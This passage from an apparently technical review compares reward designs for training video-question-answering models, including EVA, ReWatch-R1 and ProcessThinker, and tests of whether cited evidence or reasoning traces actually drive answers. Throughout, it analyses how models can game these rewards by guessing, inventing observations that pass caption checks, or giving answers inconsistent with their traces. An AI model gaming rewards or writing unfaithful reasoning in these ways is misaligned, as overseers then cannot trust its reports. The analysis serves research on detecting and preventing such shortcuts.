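The idea comes from Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TimeSearch-R*, who had a model answer a second time using only the frames it had found by searching. They add the second score to the ordinary correctness reward, whereas EVA pays for a right answer only if the judge confirms it. Leaving out TimeSearch-R's format reward, and assuming that EVA has called its tool at least once, the rewards are:

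| Model's answer | Second answer, from the frames | TimeSearch-R | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right or wrong | 0 | 0.05 |

Zhang and colleagues set the compensation for using the tool at 0.05, well below the 0.20 to 0.25 that a random guess among five or four options would average under an ordinary correctness reward. If the compensation were 0.25, a model that called the tool, ignored the frames and guessed among four options would average 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.44. With 0.05 it averages 0.29. The judge lowers this further, because two independent guesses are both right one time in sixteen.

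GRPO partly undoes this choice. In a group with two confirmed right answers and six wrong ones, three of which followed a tool call, the wrong answers get advantages of −0.52 with the tool and −0.64 without it, a small difference. But if all eight answers are wrong and four rollouts used the tool, those four get +1 and the others −1. *VideoBrain* (2026) gives a reward of 0.2 for appropriate tool use before a wrong answer, so that a model doesn't stop searching when right answers are rare. In an all-wrong group, however, a reward of 0.2 has the same effect as one of 0.05.

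The published rule also gives EVA less reward for a right answer when the judge is wrong (0) than for a wrong answer (0.05). If the judge fails on every rollout, a program that followed the rule literally would push EVA towards wrong answers. This could happen on questions whose evidence is spread across the video, because the judge sees only the last batch of frames. TimeSearch-R avoids that problem by keeping the frames from every search.

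### Luck and shared preferences

Suppose half the rollouts in a large group find useful frames, which give EVA and the judge each an independent 90% chance of being right. The other half find nothing useful. Ignoring the 0.05, the expected advantage of the useful searches over the useless ones depends on how the two models behave without evidence:

| EVA and the judge, without useful frames | Chance that both are right | Gap, correctness reward | Gap, EVA's rule |
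|---|---|---|---|
| Guess separately among four options | 6% | 1.31 | 1.51 |
| Eliminate two options, then guess separately | 25% | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| Eliminate two options, then prefer the same one | 50% | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Each get the answer from the text 90% of the time | 81% | 0 | 0 |

The judge therefore helps against lucky guesses, but not against guesses that come from a preference it shares with EVA. EVA and its judge began as the same model, so they are likely to find the same options plausible. In the VidGround tests, this base model answered 39.2% of VideoMME questions correctly without the video.

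### EVA's results and the missing ablation

With roughly 20 to 40 frames' worth of visual tokens per video, EVA's accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | LongVideoBench | MLVU | VideoMME | LVBench | Video-Holmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 32 frames | 43.2 | 48.4 | 53.6 | 31.6 | 27.8 |
| Video-R1, 32 frames | 52.7 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| EVA before GRPO | 53.2 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 36.0 | 32.9 |
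| EVA after GRPO | 55.0 | 68.3 | 60.2 | 43.3 | 37.2 |

The paper's running text gives slightly lower final scores on VideoMME and Video-Holmes and much lower ones on MLVU (60.5%) and LVBench (38.1%), without explaining the differences. With those figures, EVA would score about the same as Video-R1 on MLVU.

Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the judge's reward with an ordinary correctness reward. Their one test of the GRPO stage compared training on multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and a mix of both, and the mix did best on VideoMME. Only a tenth of the final training questions used the judge, so it may have contributed little to the gains. Zhang and colleagues report that the model could still earn rewards by guessing plausible answers that the frames didn't support, and they added the open-ended questions to prevent this.

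Pan and colleagues did test the second answer on its own, also with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of searches that found enough frames to answer the question fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. Around step 300, training collapsed and the model stopped searching. The best version with the second answer scored 66.6% on VideoMME, against 65.1% for ordinary GRPO before the collapse, so the main benefit was that the model kept searching.

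Filtering the questions affected accuracy more. Pan and colleagues removed those the model could answer from four frames and those it couldn't answer even after extensive searching. Without this filter, the same method scored 62.8%, below the untrained model's 65.1%.

*VideoGym* (2026) more directly discourages the model from skipping searches by lowering the reward for correct answers given without any retrieval. It also adds a bonus when the retrieved evidence matches the text of the correct option.

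### ReWatch-R1 and its observations

In September 2025, a different team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba) released *ReWatch-R1*. They also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but their model receives all its frames at the beginning, up to 192 in training. Its trace alternates between actions, such as looking up an event, and observations, which describe what the model finds. The model writes both as text and never receives new frames, so it only simulates watching the clip again.

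The reward checks the observations in two ways:

1. A program extracts the actions and observations from the trace.
2. Qwen3-30B, a text-only model, compares each observation with a detailed caption of the video. The average of these scores is $r_{\text{obs}}$.
3. The same text-only model tries to answer the question from the actions and observations alone. If it succeeds, $r_{\text{rea}}$ is 1, and otherwise 0.
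4. The program combines these scores with the correctness and format rewards:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\,(1 + r_{\text{obs}} + r_{\text{rea}}) + r_{\text{fmt}}$$

A wrong answer earns nothing for its observations. Take a group of eight rollouts on the missile question, and suppose the caption mentions the Russian notice. Leaving out the format reward, the totals and advantages might be:

| Rollouts | Answer | Observation | $r_{\text{obs}}$ | $r_{\text{rea}}$ | Total | Advantage | Advantage, ordinary GRPO |
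|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | A Russian subscription notice appears | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.22 | +0.77 |
| 2 | Right | The missile climbs | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.41 | +0.77 |
| 1 | Right | A narrator asks viewers to subscribe (invented) | 0 | 1 | 2 | +0.41 | +0.77 |
| 3 | Wrong | Any | – | – | 0 | −1.22 | −1.29 |

The useful observation gets the largest advantage. A true but useless observation and an invented one both get about half the advantage they would get under ordinary GRPO, so training still reinforces both in this group. The useless one sometimes gets a larger advantage than the table shows, because the text-only model can guess the answer or eliminate options.

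Checking against a caption can also reward a guess. If the frames miss the pop-up but the caption mentions it, a model that guesses A and writes "a YouTube notice appears" passes both checks. A correct observation fails if the caption leaves that detail out. The two checks still work better together than either would alone. A model could score well on $r_{\text{obs}}$ by writing one safe observation, which is also the weakness of Video-R2's timestamp reward, but the observation must also help answer the question to earn $r_{\text{rea}}$ reliably.

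### What the evidence reward added

Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO on the same 40,000 questions with and without the two evidence scores. Average accuracy, in per cent, on five reasoning benchmarks and four general ones was:

| Training | Reasoning, 192 frames | Reasoning, 384 frames | General, 192 frames | General, 384 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.3 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 51.9 |
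| Then GRPO, correctness only | 34.9 | 35.6 | 53.9 | 53.4 |
| Then GRPO, with the evidence scores | 35.5 | 35.8 | 54.2 | 54.6 |

The evidence scores added 0.2 to 1.2 points of accuracy. This appears to come from one run of each version, so some or all of the gain could be chance. At 384 frames, accuracy fell on two of the five reasoning benchmarks. The fine-tuning data mattered more: in the same setup at 192 frames, a model fine-tuned on Video-R1's traces averaged 29.7% on the reasoning benchmarks, 3.5 points below the one fine-tuned on ReWatch's. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the observations became more truthful.

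Zhang and colleagues also tested how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer the training questions without the video. They used 5,000 questions from each dataset that their fine-tuned model had answered correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 68.9% of Video-R1's multiple-choice questions and 29.4% of ReWatch's questions. They compare the 29.4% with 25% for random guessing. But half of ReWatch's questions are open-ended, and if the sample included those, the rate on its multiple-choice questions could be much higher. Half of the 40,000 GRPO questions came from Video-R1 and another dataset. When a question is easy to answer without the video, the text-only model can often answer it correctly regardless of what the observations contain.

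### ProcessThinker: scoring a step by how often it leads to the right answer

Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, published in June 2026, score each reasoning step without asking a judge to read it. They first taught the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to divide its traces into marked steps. During GRPO, the program cuts a trace off after each step and has the model finish it four times. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the process reward averages the scores of up to six steps:

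$$R_{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{\text{right continuations from step } i}{4}$$

Suppose a trace on the missile question begins with "The video shows a missile", and the model knows nothing else. Each continuation is a guess among four options, so this useless step scores 0.25 on average. If the model can rule out two wrong options before guessing, the same step scores 0.5, and if the wording lets the model guess correctly 90% of the time, it scores 0.9. The score measures how easily the model can answer after the step, whether or not the step helped. Subtracting the model's success rate just before the step would give a useless step an expected score of zero.

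Wu and colleagues use a threshold that removes some of the reward for guessing. If a trace's average is below 0.5, the program replaces its process reward with a small penalty that cancels its bonus for writing more steps. A trace of six useless steps followed by blind guesses would reach the threshold only 0.7% of the time, but this rises to 58% if two options are eliminated. A lucky guess can also pass if the model writes it into the trace. If the third and last step ends with "so the answer is A" and A is correct, every continuation will probably copy the A and that step will score 1. The trace would then reach the threshold about 63% of the time, even if the first two steps were useless.

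The results are better than those for ReWatch-R1's evidence scores. All figures are percentages:

| Training | VideoMMMU | MMVU | VideoMathQA | LongVideoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 62.9 | 65.6 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 56.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.8 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 68.5 | 53.8 |
| Then GRPO, answers only | 60.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| Then GRPO, answers and steps | 61.7 | 67.5 | 27.9 | 74.6 | 57.9 |
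| Then GRPO, steps only | 63.3 | 68.5 | 31.7 | 75.4 | 59.7 |

Scoring only the steps beat scoring only the answers by 2.2 points on average. Nearly half of that comes from VideoMathQA, where the gain amounts to 16 questions out of a set that, judging by the percentages, has 420. Scoring steps also used much more computation, because the model writes up to 96 continuations for every question (four responses, six steps each, four continuations per step). Wu and colleagues name this computation as their main limitation, along with noise in the scores and the scores' dependence on where the steps begin and end. A fairer test would give the answers-only version the same computation, for example by sampling many more responses per question.

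### When the second answer is also a guess

All three methods treat a second model's right answer as a sign that the evidence was good, but that model can guess, eliminate options or recognise the wording of a right answer, just as the first can. Agreement rewards such as GRPO-CARE and ACRE have a similar problem, because the second answer is produced with the video and options still available.

A control would make the second answer more informative. EVA's judge could also answer with blank frames, and ReWatch-R1's text-only model could answer with no observations. Rewarding only the improvement over that control would remove the incentive for shortcuts that work from the text alone. It could still reward a shortcut that uses the video, such as choosing the list of outfits that looks most familiar in a sitcom question.

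*SER* (2026) uses a referee model to grade the evidence in a trace. Each claim names an object, a region of the frame and a time, and the referee grades whether the claim is relevant and correctly located. The referee doesn't reward a claim just because a later guess was right, but a claim can meet both criteria even if the model that wrote it never used it to choose the answer.

### Blacking out what the model cites

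To test whether answers depend on the regions a model cites, researchers can remove those regions. In November 2026, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, who also found that ordinary GRPO didn't weaken their model on CLEVRER, ran such a test on models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They had trained the models to cite a time span and a box in the frame for every reasoning step. Each model answered three times:

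1. It answered with the original video, and the researchers recorded the boxes it cited.
2. It answered again with those boxes blacked out.
3. It answered a third time with boxes of the same size blacked out at random positions in the same frames.

The measure is the share of originally right answers that became wrong. Without the third run, a high share might only show that black boxes confuse the model. Pooled over five models for each dataset, the results were:

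| Dataset | Cited boxes blacked out | Random boxes blacked out | Difference in percentage points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 (4.5 to 6.0) |
| NExT-QA | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |

On CLEVRER's computer-generated clips, the answers depended more on the cited boxes than on other parts of the frame. That difference was very small on NExT-QA's real videos, although the citations passed the usual check. An object detector agreed well with 60% to 62% of the cited boxes there, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes.

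The way Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy made the training traces gave them reason to expect the NExT-QA result. A larger model, which had been given the right answer, named a few visible people or objects and a frame for each, and a detector drew the boxes. Each citation covered about two of the 16 frames, but the people and objects that the trained models named were visible in 14 on average, so they could still be seen in most of the video after the masking. The researchers had also attached the same steps to both a right and a wrong option, so the model couldn't learn from the steps which option to choose. In 92 of 100 traces they checked by hand, the steps only located or described something and never addressed a cause.

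For two of the models, they then blacked out the people and objects named in the traces in every frame. This changed 10.2% of right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.5% when they masked an equal area elsewhere. The answers depended on what the traces named, but not on the particular frames cited. In the missile clip, hiding the missile in two frames would change little, but hiding a pop-up that appears in only one frame could remove all the evidence for A.

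This kind of test checks whether the evidence is necessary for the answer, whereas EVA's judge checks whether it is sufficient. A positive result still doesn't show that the model reached its answer through the written trace. On CLEVRER, models trained to answer without traces depended on the annotated evidence at least as much as most of the models that wrote traces. A small difference is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the cited box or found the same information elsewhere. When the cited boxes were blacked out, the NExT-QA models cited a different box in the same frame in 67% to 74% of steps, which fits the explanation that they found the information elsewhere.

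Comparing against random boxes can also mislead. One model trained only on NExT-QA traces put most of its CLEVRER boxes in the wrong place, yet masking those boxes changed more answers than masking random ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where the random boxes covered another object, so the first comparison had mostly shown that objects matter more than empty background.

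### Planting false reasoning

Masking changes the video, and the model then writes a new trace. In a February 2026 experiment with questions about still images, Zhao and colleagues instead kept the image unchanged and planted reasoning in the model's trace. If the question is whether a lamp is above a table, for example, the planted trace begins with the statement that the image shows it is not.

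Planting a false statement at the start of the trace lowered accuracy in the open models tested, including Video-R1, and planting a true one raised it. Adding "But I think" after the false statement recovered some of the loss. The models whose accuracy fell least were also the ones whose traces most often contradicted their answers, so their robustness came partly from giving answers that didn't follow from their traces.

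A better response would be to notice that the false statement conflicts with the image and correct it in the trace. Commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sometimes did this. They lost less accuracy, and their answers agreed with their traces more often. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues couldn't write the false statement into these models' traces and could only instruct them to begin with it.

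Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and added true or false captions and reasoning to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. The model became much better at resisting false captions but improved less on false reasoning, and its reasoning traces still grew less consistent with its answers as training went on. Rewarding only correct answers whose traces matched them preserved consistency. But when the researchers combined that reward with the added text, the model learned to follow the true text, which easily earned the full reward, and didn't learn to tell it from the false text.
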